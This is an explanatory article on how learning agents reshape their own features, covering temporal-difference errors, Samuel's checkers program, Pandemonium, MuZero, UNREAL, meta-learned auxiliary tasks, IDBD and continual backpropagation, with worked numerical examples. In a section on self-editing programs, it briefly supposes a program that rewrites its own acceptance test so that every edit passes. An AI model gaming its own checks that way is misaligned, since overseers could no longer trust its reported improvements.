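# How self-improving AI systems feed learning signals back into their own representations

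## What it means to feed a learning signal back into a representation

A learning agent acts, receives the consequences and changes itself so that it acts better later. It usually starts by turning its raw input into a more manageable set of internal quantities, called its representation, and computes everything else from them. It does this because a single camera image can hold millions of numbers, and checkers allows far more games than any machine could explore. Each quantity in the representation is a feature, which might be one side's lead in pieces in a checkers program or the activity of a single unit in a neural network.

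The agent cannot take into account anything its features leave out. If a checkers program's features count pieces without marking which ones are kings, the program will treat a king and an ordinary piece alike, however long it trains.

Engineers used to choose a system's features themselves. A self-improving system takes over part of that job. It acts using its current features, computes a quantity from the results, such as an error, a reward or a usefulness score, and uses that quantity to change the features it will use next. A learning signal is any quantity used to change the system, whether by altering its features or in some other way. Designers hope that better features will lead to better predictions and plans, which will then provide better evidence about which features to build. One concern is that the same system produces both the features and much of the evidence for judging them.

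### The parts of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, has the most developed vocabulary for the parts involved. For a robot vacuum cleaner that has to find its charger, the observation is the current output of its camera and battery gauge. From the observation, the robot computes features such as "charger in view", "battery low" and "floor clear ahead", each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false. The value function turns these features into one number, an estimate of the total future reward from the present situation, with later reward counted for less. The policy uses the same features to choose an action.

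Many agents also have a model of the world, which predicts the next features and reward from the current features and a possible action. To plan, the agent tries out actions in the model and applies the value function to the predicted results. It can then take the action that came out best, or correct its value estimate for the current situation to match the result of planning. In the second case, planning produces a learning signal without any new experience.

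The value function, policy and model all take the features as input. Changing one feature therefore disturbs all three, and weights that suited the old feature may not suit the new one.

### The temporal-difference error

The learning signal at the centre of much of reinforcement learning is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Suppose the agent leaves a situation s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The error is

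δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value function and γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent discounts later reward. A positive error means that things went better than the estimate.

In the simplest case, the value is a weighted sum of the features, and the learning rule changes each weight by the step size times the error times the activity of its feature. If all three of the robot's features are active, (1, 1, 1), with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the value is 0.7. The robot docks, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. With no next situation to value, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.03, to 0.53, 0.23 and 0.03. The same situation now has a value of 0.79, so a second identical docking would give an error of 0.21. Each repetition reduces the error by 30%.

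The third feature had a weight of 0 and so contributed nothing to the estimate, yet its weight increases by the same 0.03 as that of the feature that contributed most. The rule divides the error among features according to how active they are, regardless of whether they help predict the reward. If a clear floor has nothing to do with docking, its weight will fall again only after later episodes in which the floor is clear and no reward follows.

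Most errors arise in the middle of an episode, before any reward has arrived. If the robot moves from its situation of value 0.7 to one of value 0.9, with no reward and γ at 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11. Both values are the agent's own estimates, computed from its own features. Learning from such errors works well in many settings because real rewards eventually correct the chain of estimates, but a flawed representation still affects the errors used to correct it.

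Now suppose that half of the chargers the robot meets are dead. Its features are (1, 1, 1) whether or not the charger works, and the reward is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The value will settle near 0.5, and the error will keep swinging between about +0.5 and −0.5. No choice of weights can fix this, because the features are the same in both cases. Adding a feature for the charger's indicator light would. But the size of the remaining errors does not show that the light is the missing feature, and the robot would see the same errors if working chargers failed at random and no feature could help.

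### Three depths of change

The shallowest change a learning signal can make is to reweight fixed features, as in the docking example. It can also change the features themselves. For instance, "charger in view" might come to respond only to chargers with a lit indicator, or the agent might add a separate feature for the light. The deepest change is to the process that makes features, which includes how often the agent proposes new ones, what it builds them from, and what test it uses to decide which to keep. For example, an agent might find that features built from its recent mistakes outlast features built at random, and then build more of them from mistakes.

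The deeper a change, the more evidence an agent needs to judge it. An agent can see the effect of a new weight the next time it visits the same situation. With a new feature, the surrounding weights need time to adjust before the agent can tell whether the feature is useful. To judge a new way of making features, the agent has to watch a whole population of the resulting features succeed or fail.

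A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze fits this scheme awkwardly. Error signals shaped its features during training, and those features may be very good. After training, each new input still produces new activity in the network's units, but the rule that computes the activity stays the same. The distinction depends on that rule, so a frozen network has a learned representation but no feedback into it. The quality of a system's features is therefore poor evidence that a feedback cycle is running.

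An agent that only writes notes to a memory, which a frozen network then reads, is harder to classify. It may well improve, since a note that the charger by the stairs is dead can substitute for the missing feature. If the memory counts as part of the system, the same camera image also now leads to different internal quantities. But the network processes the notes with features that were fixed in training, so they can help only where it is already able to encode what they describe. It seems best to say that such an agent changes its input but not how it makes features.

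When a program edits its own code, the depth of the change depends on which lines it edits. Changing a constant in the scoring formula is reweighting. Rewriting the routine that reads the camera changes the features, and rewriting the routine that proposes and tests features changes the process. An edit is feedback only if a learning signal decides whether it stays. If the program may also rewrite the test that makes this decision, nothing stops it from adopting a test that every edit passes.

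### Samuel and Selfridge

Attempts to go beyond reweighting are nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that scored a board position by a weighted sum of terms, or features. These were the piece advantage, whose role Samuel fixed by hand, and sixteen others. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backward from those scores to the current position, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

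The learning signal, which Samuel called delta, was the difference between this backed-up score and the score saved from the program's previous move. Delta closely resembles the TD error but includes no reward. The program tracked how often the sign of each term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations. After every move, the term with the weakest correlation received a mark against it. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list of twenty-two and replaced it with the term at the top, which started from zero. On average, the program replaced one term every eight moves, and a discarded term got another chance after 176 moves.

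Samuel saw that this was circular, because the scoring formula was judged only against itself. To counter it, he relied on look-ahead, which makes a crude formula less harmful the further it goes, and on the fixed piece-advantage term. Without that fixed term, he noted, the program might have kept only terms irrelevant to good play, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes and so would make successive scores agree perfectly.

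In a first series of 28 games, the learning copy of the program, Alpha, played a copy called Beta that held its formula fixed during each game. Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the program discarded and replaced 29 different terms. Samuel found the learning surprisingly fast but erratic, in part because new terms became dominant on too little evidence. He slowed the replacement to one term every 32 moves and made several other repairs. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, and they cannot isolate the effect of swapping terms, since the program swapped them in both series. Samuel, rather than the program, altered the process for choosing features between the two series.

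A separate version of the program learned by rote, storing positions with their backed-up scores. When the look-ahead reached a stored position, it gained the depth of the earlier search without repeating it. With some 53,000 positions on tape, this version opened well and recognised most winning and losing endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant gain there would take at least twenty times as many positions. The version with adjustable terms had weak openings and a good middle game. This is roughly what one would expect if features are useful because they carry experience over to positions the program has never encountered.

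How far Samuel's program changed its representation is debatable. A sum of 16 terms drawn from a list of 38 is the same as a sum of all 38 with 22 weights held at zero, so the swapping could also be seen as a kind of reweighting that saves computation. The program could use only terms on the list. Samuel had written 27 simple terms and added some combinations of them, such as "A holds and B does not". Including four combinations for each pair would have added 1,404 terms, too many to use at once. He would have preferred the program to generate its own terms, but wrote that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". In 1967, his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* replaced the weighted sum with tables that score combinations of terms. He thought the tables were much better, though the program still could not beat the masters.

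In *Pandemonium*, Oliver Selfridge (1959), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a way to generate features as part of a model for recognising patterns that nobody could specify adequately in advance. The model has four levels of small components, which he called demons. The lowest level holds the data, and each "subdemon" on the second level computes one feature. Each demon on the third level represents a possible answer and adds up the features using its own weights. A single demon at the top picks the answer with the highest total. Learning adjusts the weights, which also show how useful each subdemon is, since a feature contributes little if every answer gives it a low weight. The model drops the least useful subdemons and makes replacements from the most useful ones, either by altering one at random or by combining two. Selfridge deliberately built the model from nearly independent parts,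 arguing that this makes it easier to modify than a machine in which every part interacts with every other.

Breeding can reach features that no person put on a list, but it searches blindly through an enormous space. Six yes-or-no inputs have 64 possible combinations of values, so they allow 2⁶⁴ different yes-or-no features, about 18 quintillion. Breeding only from proven parents narrows the search, but it can also exclude useful features. Suppose that reward follows when exactly one of two features is active, and that all four combinations occur equally often. Neither feature alone helps predict the reward, which follows half the time whether that feature is active or not. The best weighted sum gives both a weight of zero. Both features would be marked for removal under either Samuel's correlations or Selfridge's measure of worth, even though together they predict the reward perfectly.

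So both men had a way to discard bad features, but neither had a dependable source of good ones. That problem was still unsolved in 1999, when Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that learning is easy when the right features stand out in the representation and hard otherwise. He predicted that the field would spend decades getting machines to construct features for themselves (quoted in Johnston, 2023, *The Construction of Reality in an AI*). His later agent design, the OaK architecture, makes feature construction one stage in a continuing cycle.

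An agent with a steady supply of new features could repeat such a cycle any number of times, but each round might not make it better. The weights in Samuel's second series began to settle after about thirty games, and he judged that his tests had "reached the stage of diminishing returns". This is unsurprising with a fixed list of terms. For a system that makes its own features, the questions are whether it keeps improving for as long as experience and computation continue, and, if it stops, what caused it to stop.

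## Prediction errors that reshape features by gradient descent

Samuel's checkers program could replace a weak feature with another from its list, but it could not improve a feature it already had. A neural network can, because it computes each feature using adjustable weights, and training can use the error at the output to adjust them. The standard method is gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

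### How an error reaches a feature

A feature in a network has weights on both sides. Its incoming weights set how strongly each input excites it, and its outgoing weight sets how much it contributes to the value estimate. The docking example changed only the outgoing weights. An incoming weight changes by

step size × error × outgoing weight × input

The product includes the input because a weight whose input was zero contributed nothing to the error. It includes the outgoing weight because that weight determines how much the estimate would have changed if the feature had been slightly stronger. A negative outgoing weight reverses the correction, since strengthening the feature then lowers the estimate.

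Gradient descent mostly refines features that the agent already relies on. At the first docking, the error was 0.3, the step size was 0.1, and the three outgoing weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Suppose each feature's activity is its incoming weight times its input, and all the inputs and initial incoming weights are 1. The incoming weights then change by 0.015, 0.006 and 0. The third does not change because the agent does not yet use that feature. Its outgoing weight does rise to 0.03, as before, so the second docking will change its incoming weight slightly. The second error is about 0.20, which changes the incoming weights by about 0.0106 for the first feature and 0.0006 for the third.

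The rule requires features that vary continuously. A feature that is strictly 1 or 0 usually does not respond to a tiny change in an incoming weight, so networks use graded units, and the product includes another factor for how steeply the unit responds at its current input. When a feature lies several layers from the output, the calculation, called backpropagation, runs backward one layer at a time, multiplying by the weights along each path and adding the results across paths.

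The same rule can solve the dead-charger problem, where the errors stayed at about +0.5 for working chargers and −0.5 for dead ones. Suppose the indicator light feeds into the feature "charger in view" with an incoming weight of zero, and the feature has an outgoing weight of 0.4. At a working charger the light's input is 1, so its incoming weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.02. At a dead charger the input is 0, so the weight doesn't change. After a few dozen dockings, the feature will respond noticeably more strongly to lit chargers, because the positive errors coincide with the light being on. If lit chargers failed at random half the time, positive and negative errors would coincide with the light equally often and the changes would cancel.

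Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, was an early success for networks that learn their own features. Bacon and Precup (2018) note in *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning* that it combined reinforcement learning with a two-layer network and reached an unprecedented level of play against a human champion.

The TD error depends on the agent's own value estimates, so changing a feature also changes the targets for later learning. Designers often slow this change by computing the targets from an older copy of the weights.

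### Auxiliary predictions

If the robot docks only once a day, its features can learn very little from the reward, but its camera takes new images all day. The robot can use those images to learn auxiliary predictions, which are quantities an agent learns to predict because doing so shapes its features. The agent may never use the predictions themselves. When a feature feeds several outputs, its learning signal is the sum of each output's error times the feature's outgoing weight to that output. For example, the robot might also predict collisions, and "floor clear ahead", the feature with no weight in the value estimate, might have an outgoing weight of −0.8 to this prediction. If the robot predicts a collision at 0.5 and none happens, the error is −0.5, and the feature's incoming weight rises by 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) × 1 = 0.04. The first docking did not change this weight.

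At DeepMind, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent called UNREAL on this idea. Its image-processing layers feed a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier moments, and the agent computes its policy and value from the recurrent layer's output. Three extra tasks share these layers:

- In pixel control, the agent divides the image into a 20-by-20 grid and learns which actions would most change the pixels in each cell. The errors reach both the recurrent layer and the image layers.
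- In reward prediction, it sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. These errors reach only the image layers.
- In value replay, it trains its value function again on recent experience.

UNREAL can train its reward predictor on rewarding moments half the time, however rare they are, without biasing the policy or the value function, because the agent never uses the predictor's output to choose actions.

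On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance. The same agent without the extra tasks averaged 54%, and UNREAL reached that agent's best score in about a tenth of the steps. On 57 Atari video games, the field's most common benchmark, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human level, but its median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores pull up the mean. These averages come from the best three of 50 settings of the learning rate and one other parameter. UNREAL also did better across the range of settings, so the gain does not seem to depend on that selection.

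The choice of prediction made a large difference. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues found that learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, and both worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but left the final score lower than with no extra task. They suspected that it drew the network toward irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. Auxiliary predictions can therefore hurt performance, and designers may not know in advance which ones will.

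Pixel control has a related weakness. The review *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that weighting it too heavily could bias the features toward whatever changes the pixels most, and might draw the agent to places full of random change. Pixel control still helped in Labyrinth, where the walls and floors shimmer, but its designers kept its weight in the total loss between 0.01 and 0.1.

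Jaderberg and colleagues also tried training the agent to maximize the activation of each of its network's hidden units. This improved scores on the one level where they tested it. A similar idea has a much larger role in the OaK architecture.

### Models that predict only reward, value and policy

The choice of what to predict also matters for models used in planning. Many earlier models learned to reproduce the next image, which used most of their capacity on detail that may have no bearing on reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, an agent whose model is trained to predict only reward, value and policy.

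MuZero has three parts. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a set of features with no prescribed meaning. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function computes a value and a policy from any hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search that simulates many sequences of actions in the model and explores the promising ones more. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

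For training, MuZero takes a stored stretch of experience, encodes the first situation, and runs the dynamics function forward through the next five actions it really took. At each step it compares:

- the predicted reward with the reward it received
- the predicted policy with how often the search had tried each action
- the predicted value with what followed, meaning the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next several rewards plus the search's own estimate of the situation they led to.

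The errors pass back through all five steps into all three functions, so training still corrects a feature that caused no error at the first step but made the reward prediction wrong at the fifth. The results of planning reshape the features that the next round of planning depends on.

MuZero was not given the rules of the board games it played, but it slightly surpassed AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had them, at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. Its median score on the 57 Atari games was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. MuZero used 20 billion frames, while R2D2 used 37.5 billion. A second version re-ran the search on old experience using the latest network, which produced fresh targets without new play. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with that much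 experience.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training objective with that of R2D2, which has no model or search, and trained the resulting agent on Ms. Pacman. It learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. They conjectured that search provides a stronger learning signal. The comparison covers one game and removes the model, the search and the separate policy output together, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from better features. Another result suggests that the feedback matters. A fully trained MuZero played Atari games well even with a single search simulation per move, and extra search helped only slightly. The network seems to have learned much of what search would add by the end of training.

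It may seem odd that a model can ignore most of the world and still support good plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is possible. Planning by value repeats one calculation, the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a situation s with

the average of r + γv(s′)

where v is the current value function, and the average runs over the actions the policy might take and the next situations s′ that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same update in every situation for every policy and function in those sets.

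If the robot's values are always weighted sums of its three features, the average value of the next situation is the same weighted sum of the average next features. A model that correctly predicts the reward and the average next level of each feature, for every action, is therefore as good as a perfect model for any value function the robot can represent. It doesn't need to predict anything else in the camera image, such as the clock on the wall. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the same contrast with classical approaches, which may model parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

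Adding policies or functions makes equivalence harder to achieve. Grimm and colleagues proved that in an environment with S situations and A actions, the set of models equivalent under m independent policies and k independent functions has at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. Functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others, and a similar condition applies to the policies. For example, if an environment has 10 situations, 2 actions and known rewards, specifying how it moves between situations takes 180 free numbers. Two policies and three functions leave at most 140 dimensions. Two policies and ten functions leave zero, so only the true model remains.

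They also proved that the usual method, choosing the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the agent's limited class of models contains one. The method uses capacity to predict transitions accurately whether or not the values depend on them.

The principle is limiting for an agent that keeps changing, because equivalence holds only for the listed policies and functions, and new features allow new value functions. If the robot later has to dock at six o'clock, its old model will be useless for that, since the errors that trained it did not require it to represent the time. MuZero retrains its model as its values and policy change, so the model can follow gradual shifts, but a sudden change of goal is harder. An agent that models only what its present values depend on may lack the features that better values would need.

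### Learning what to predict

In UNREAL and MuZero, researchers chose what the network should predict. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, let the agent make part of that choice. Their "questions" are value functions that predict some other number in place of the reward. For example, the robot might predict how much light will reach its camera over the next minute, counting later light for less. A separate question network generates these numbers from the observations that follow each moment.

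Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent makes ten ordinary updates, during which errors in its answers to the questions reshape its features. The outer loop then computes how small changes to the question network's weights would have affected the main-task loss, summed over those updates. It adjusts the weights, and therefore the questions, to reduce that loss. This signal is a meta-gradient, a gradient traced back through the learning process.

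In their strictest test, Veeriah and colleagues blocked main-task errors from reaching the features directly, so only the discovered questions could shape them. The agent still learned optimal policies in two small grid-like worlds. On Atari, it learned policies comparable to those that IMPALA, a strong standard agent, had learned after 200 million frames. Pixel control and reward prediction produced almost no learning on Atari under the same restriction. However, an agent whose features learned directly from main-task errors learned faster than the one that relied on discovered questions.

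When the signal was traced over only one or two inner-loop updates, the agent learned features too poor for any meaningful behaviour. A new question has to change the features before it can affect behaviour, so its usefulness is hard to judge immediately. Performance generally improved up to 25 updates but was worse at 50, perhaps because the signal became noisier. Memory use also grows with the number of updates, because the calculation has to store a copy of the agent's weights for each one.

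Main-task errors and discovered questions more usually shape the features together, and in that arrangement the results on 57 Atari games were mixed. None of the auxiliary methods beat plain IMPALA on every game. On the ten games where pixel control had helped most, discovered questions brought large gains over IMPALA in six, small gains in two and losses in two. They outperformed pixel control on those ten games, even though the selection favoured pixel control.

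DiscoRL learns the update rule itself. In *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that makes some predictions with no predefined meaning. A meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss for training both the agent's policy and those predictions. A large population of agents shares one meta-network, with each agent learning in its own environment, and the agents' performance supplies a meta-gradient for improving the meta-network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presents a forerunner of DiscoRL that also learned both what to predict and how to learn from it.

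Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on a larger set that added two more families of environments. They report that the rules matched or beat leading algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments not used for discovery, and that using more, and more varied, training environments produced better rules. Some of the discovered predictions anticipated large rewards or moments when the policy would be uncertain. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed while it trains new agents, so errors still reshape each agent's features, but the agent's experience doesn't improve the rule. In the method of Veeriah and colleagues, by contrast, the questions keep changing during a single agent's training.

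The published scores can't be used to rank the three routes. One table lists MuZero at 731% and UNREAL at 250% with similar amounts of experience, but MuZero used a much deeper network and UNREAL's settings were tuned separately for each game. Veeriah and colleagues' experiments are easier to interpret because they ran the competing auxiliary tasks on the same kind of agent. Evidence is also limited within the third route. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a "severe lack of comparison" between methods for learning these algorithms.

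### Whether gradients are enough

All three routes depend on gradient descent, which Richard Sutton thinks is not enough on its own. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he called following gradients a very slow process, because a weight moves only in a direction already known to help. He also said it gives no path to growing complexity. A network receives its random variety once, at the start of training, and learning gradually uses it up. Sutton would keep backpropagation but also add new random units for it to test, a form of generate-and-test. He argued for this in the interview without presenting measurements. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the approach.

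The earlier example of a reward that follows when exactly one of two features is active shows why variety among units matters. Once the network has learned the best weighted sum of the two features, the gradient gives no useful direction to a unit that adds them, but it can improve a unit that switches on only when both are active. Random starting weights usually provide some units of the second kind. If none remain by the time the agent needs the combination, the gradient may offer no way to learn it.

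The reply is that large networks already contain many usable features. A million random units provide a million candidate features, and gradient descent can test them all at once. As the third feature in the docking example shows, a unit's outgoing weight starts to move away from zero as soon as the unit's activity coincides with an error. Training then refines the useful candidates, and a later task may require only reweighting existing features.

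MuZero is good evidence for part of this reply, because gradient descent alone gave it features that support superhuman play in Go. It is also a counterexample to Sutton's remark in the same interview that the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on self-discovered abstractions, by which he meant something that looks further ahead than the next second. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because MuZero's model moves forward one action at a time.

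Sutton's point about speed is reasonable, though the cause of the slow learning is hard to isolate. MuZero trained on 20 billion Atari frames, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames per second. Some of that experience went into exploring the games, which would take time with any method of learning features.

His claim about growing complexity is harder to test with these experiments. They train a new network on a fixed game or set of games and report the score, so they show what gradient descent can build while the network still has its initial variety of features. A larger network would start with more candidate features and might postpone the problem, perhaps for longer than anyone needs. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow one agent through a long series of changing tasks and check whether it still forms new features late in the series. Ordinary gradient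 descent also has no step for replacing a unit that has stopped contributing, and as the unit's outgoing weight approaches zero, the signal that could make it useful again also shrinks toward zero.

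## Scoring features by usefulness and replacing the weakest

Generate-and-test adds a way to replace units that have stopped contributing, which gradient descent lacks. The agent proposes new features, tries them, keeps the useful ones and replaces the rest, much as in Samuel's and Selfridge's 1959 designs. To decide which features to keep, it needs a feature utility, a running score of how much each feature contributes to the agent's predictions, values or plans.

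### Measuring usefulness

The most direct measure of a feature's usefulness is how much worse the agent would do without it. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) apply this idea to single weights in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. They define a weight's utility as how much setting it to zero increases the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce.

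At the robot's first docking, the three weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the value was 0.7 and the reward was 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it was 0.045. Removing the first weight would lower the value to 0.2 and raise the loss to 0.32, so that weight's utility is the increase in loss, 0.275. The second weight has a utility of 0.08, and the third has a utility of 0.

To compute these scores exactly, an agent would have to run the network once more for every weight, which is hopeless in a network with millions of them. Elsayed and Mahmood instead estimate each score from the slope and curvature of the loss at the weight's current value:

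utility ≈ −slope × weight + ½ × curvature × weight²

For the robot's first weight, the slope is −0.3 and the curvature is 1, which gives an estimate of 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. The estimate is exact here only because the loss is a quadratic function of the weight. Backpropagation already computes the slope, so a version of the score that needs less computation drops the second term. But the slope is zero whenever the prediction is perfect, so this version then scores every weight zero, including the ones that made the prediction perfect.

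Even an exact score can understate the usefulness of redundant features, because each can make up for the loss of the other. Suppose the robot has two identical copies of "charger in view", each with a weight of 0.25, instead of one with a weight of 0.5. Removing both would raise the loss by 0.275, as before. Removing one raises it by only about 0.106, and even that increase disappears once the other copy's weight has grown to compensate. An agent that removed every feature it could do without individually might therefore remove both copies.

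A feature that is rarely active can also matter a lot. The robot might have a feature that detects the top of a staircase. If it is active once in 1,000 steps and has a weight of −10, its average contribution to the value estimate is 0.01 in size. A feature that is always on with a weight of 0.02 contributes twice as much on average, even though removing it would make little difference to the robot.

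New features have the opposite problem, since the rest of the network has not yet learned to use them. Elsayed and Mahmood note that a good score would count future losses as well as present ones, but the agent can measure only present ones.

### A separate step size for each weight

An agent can act on a feature's usefulness without removing anything, by learning faster from some features than from others. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm for this called IDBD, short for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta. It applies to predictions that are weighted sums of features, and it learns a separate step size for each weight. After each prediction, it computes the error δ and makes four updates for every feature i:

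βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ × max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ δ xᵢ

Here x is the feature's activity, w its weight, α the step size and β the logarithm of α. Using the logarithm keeps the step size positive. The meta-step-size θ sets how fast the step sizes change. The quantity h starts at zero and is a fading record of recent changes to the weight.

The third line is the ordinary learning rule, and the first line is new. The product δx gives the direction in which the current error pushes the weight, and h gives the direction in which the weight has recently moved. If the two agree, the weight has been taking several small steps in the same direction when it could have taken a larger one, so the step size grows. If they disagree, the weight has been overshooting, so the step size shrinks. Noise also shrinks the step size, because later errors tend to undo any change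 that noise caused.

The rule is also a form of gradient descent. The record h approximates how much higher the weight would now be if the logarithm of its step size had been slightly larger. The product of h and δx therefore estimates how much that larger step size would have reduced the current error.

The dead-charger problem shows how this separates features. Suppose working and dead chargers alternate, the value of docking has settled at 0.5, and the robot has just gained a fourth feature for the indicator light, with a weight of zero. All step sizes are 0.1, and θ is 1 to make the changes easy to see. At a working charger the error is 0.5, so every weight rises by 0.05 and every h becomes 0.05. The value of docking at a dead charger is now 0.65, so the next error is −0.65. This adds −0.65 × 0.05 to β for "charger in view", which cuts its step size by about 3%. The light is off, so its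 weight, h and step size stay the same. At the next working charger the error is about 0.49. The light's step size grows by about 2.5%, and the step size for "charger in view" falls again.

Sutton found that, on particular drifting tasks, IDBD performed better than the ordinary rule with a single step size and learned the optimal step sizes. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) later compared it with RMSProp and Adam, two standard methods for training deep networks. These also give each weight its own step size, but by dividing by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In one test, a learner received 20 random inputs. The correct weights were zero for 15 inputs and either 1 or −1 for the other five, and every 20 samples one of those five weights changed sign. A good learner should ignore the 15 inputs and keep adjusting the weights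 for the other five.

Over 200,000 steps, IDBD did as well as a learner for which the researchers had fixed the 15 weights at zero and tuned the step size of the rest. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent. All 20 inputs vary by the same amount and share one error, so their gradients are about equally large. Adam and RMSProp divide by gradient size, so they give every weight about the same step size. In a second test, the learner had to track a single drifting number from noisy observations. Faster drift requires a larger step size, but it also produces larger errors, so RMSProp lowered the step size when it should have raised it.

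Both tests used fixed inputs and linear predictions, and extending IDBD to deep networks has proved difficult. When Degris and colleagues repeated the first test with target weights of 0.1 and of 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent did not change. They described practical step-size learning for deep networks as an open question and suggested combining IDBD's approach with Adam's normalisation.

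A useful feature can also have a small step size. If the right weight for a feature is large and never changes, IDBD will eventually give it a small step size, just as it does for an irrelevant feature, because the step size reflects how much the agent still has to learn about the weight. IDBD also leaves every feature in place, so an irrelevant one keeps occupying a unit that could compute something better.

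### Continual backpropagation

*Representation Search through Generate and Test* (Mahmood and Sutton, 2013) presents a way to replace a network's weakest features. The method keeps generating and testing candidate features while the network learns, and it judges each feature largely by the size of its outgoing weights. Early versions worked only in networks with a single hidden layer, a single output and units that were strictly on or off. *Investigating Generate and Test for Online Representation Search with Softmax Outputs* (Elsayed, 2022) studies the same kind of search in networks that output a probability for each possible answer.

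Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, removed these restrictions with an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It gives every hidden unit a utility u, a running average of the unit's activity times the total size of its outgoing weights:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |activity| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

Each update then has four steps:

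1. Run the network, compute the error and adjust all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Add 1 to the age of every hidden unit and update its utility.
3. In each layer, count the units older than a set age, the maturity threshold. Multiply the count by a small replacement rate and add the result to that layer's running total.
4. When the total passes 1, take the mature unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. Then subtract 1 from the total.

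The running total lets the algorithm replace less than one unit per update on average. In one of Dohare and colleagues' image-recognition experiments, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced one unit in that layer about every 200 updates.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so replacing an old unit with it changes the network's output only by removing the old unit's contribution. The zero weights also give the new unit zero utility, which would make it the weakest in its layer. Without the maturity threshold, the algorithm would replace it at the next opportunity.

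The robot's three features show how long a new unit may need. Suppose half the chargers are dead. All three features are on at every docking, so their weights fall together as the value drops from 0.7 to 0.5, ending near 0.43, 0.13 and −0.07. Their utilities approach the absolute values of these weights, so "floor clear ahead" scores lowest, at about 0.07, and the algorithm replaces it. Suppose the new random unit responds to the indicator light.

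Without the old feature's negative weight, the value is now 0.57. At the next working charger the error is 0.43, and with a step size of 0.1 the light's outgoing weight rises from 0 to 0.043. Its utility is 0.01 × 0.043, or about 0.0004. An algorithm with no maturity threshold could discard the light feature after one docking, even though the robot needs it. If working and dead chargers alternate, the light takes about 50 dockings to overtake "battery low", when its weight is about 0.7. Dohare and colleagues used thresholds of 100 updates in one experiment and 1,000 in another, and either would be long enough here.

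Much of that wait arises because the running average starts at zero and so understates a young unit's contribution. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, corrected for this. The same correction would cut the light's wait to just over 20 dockings.

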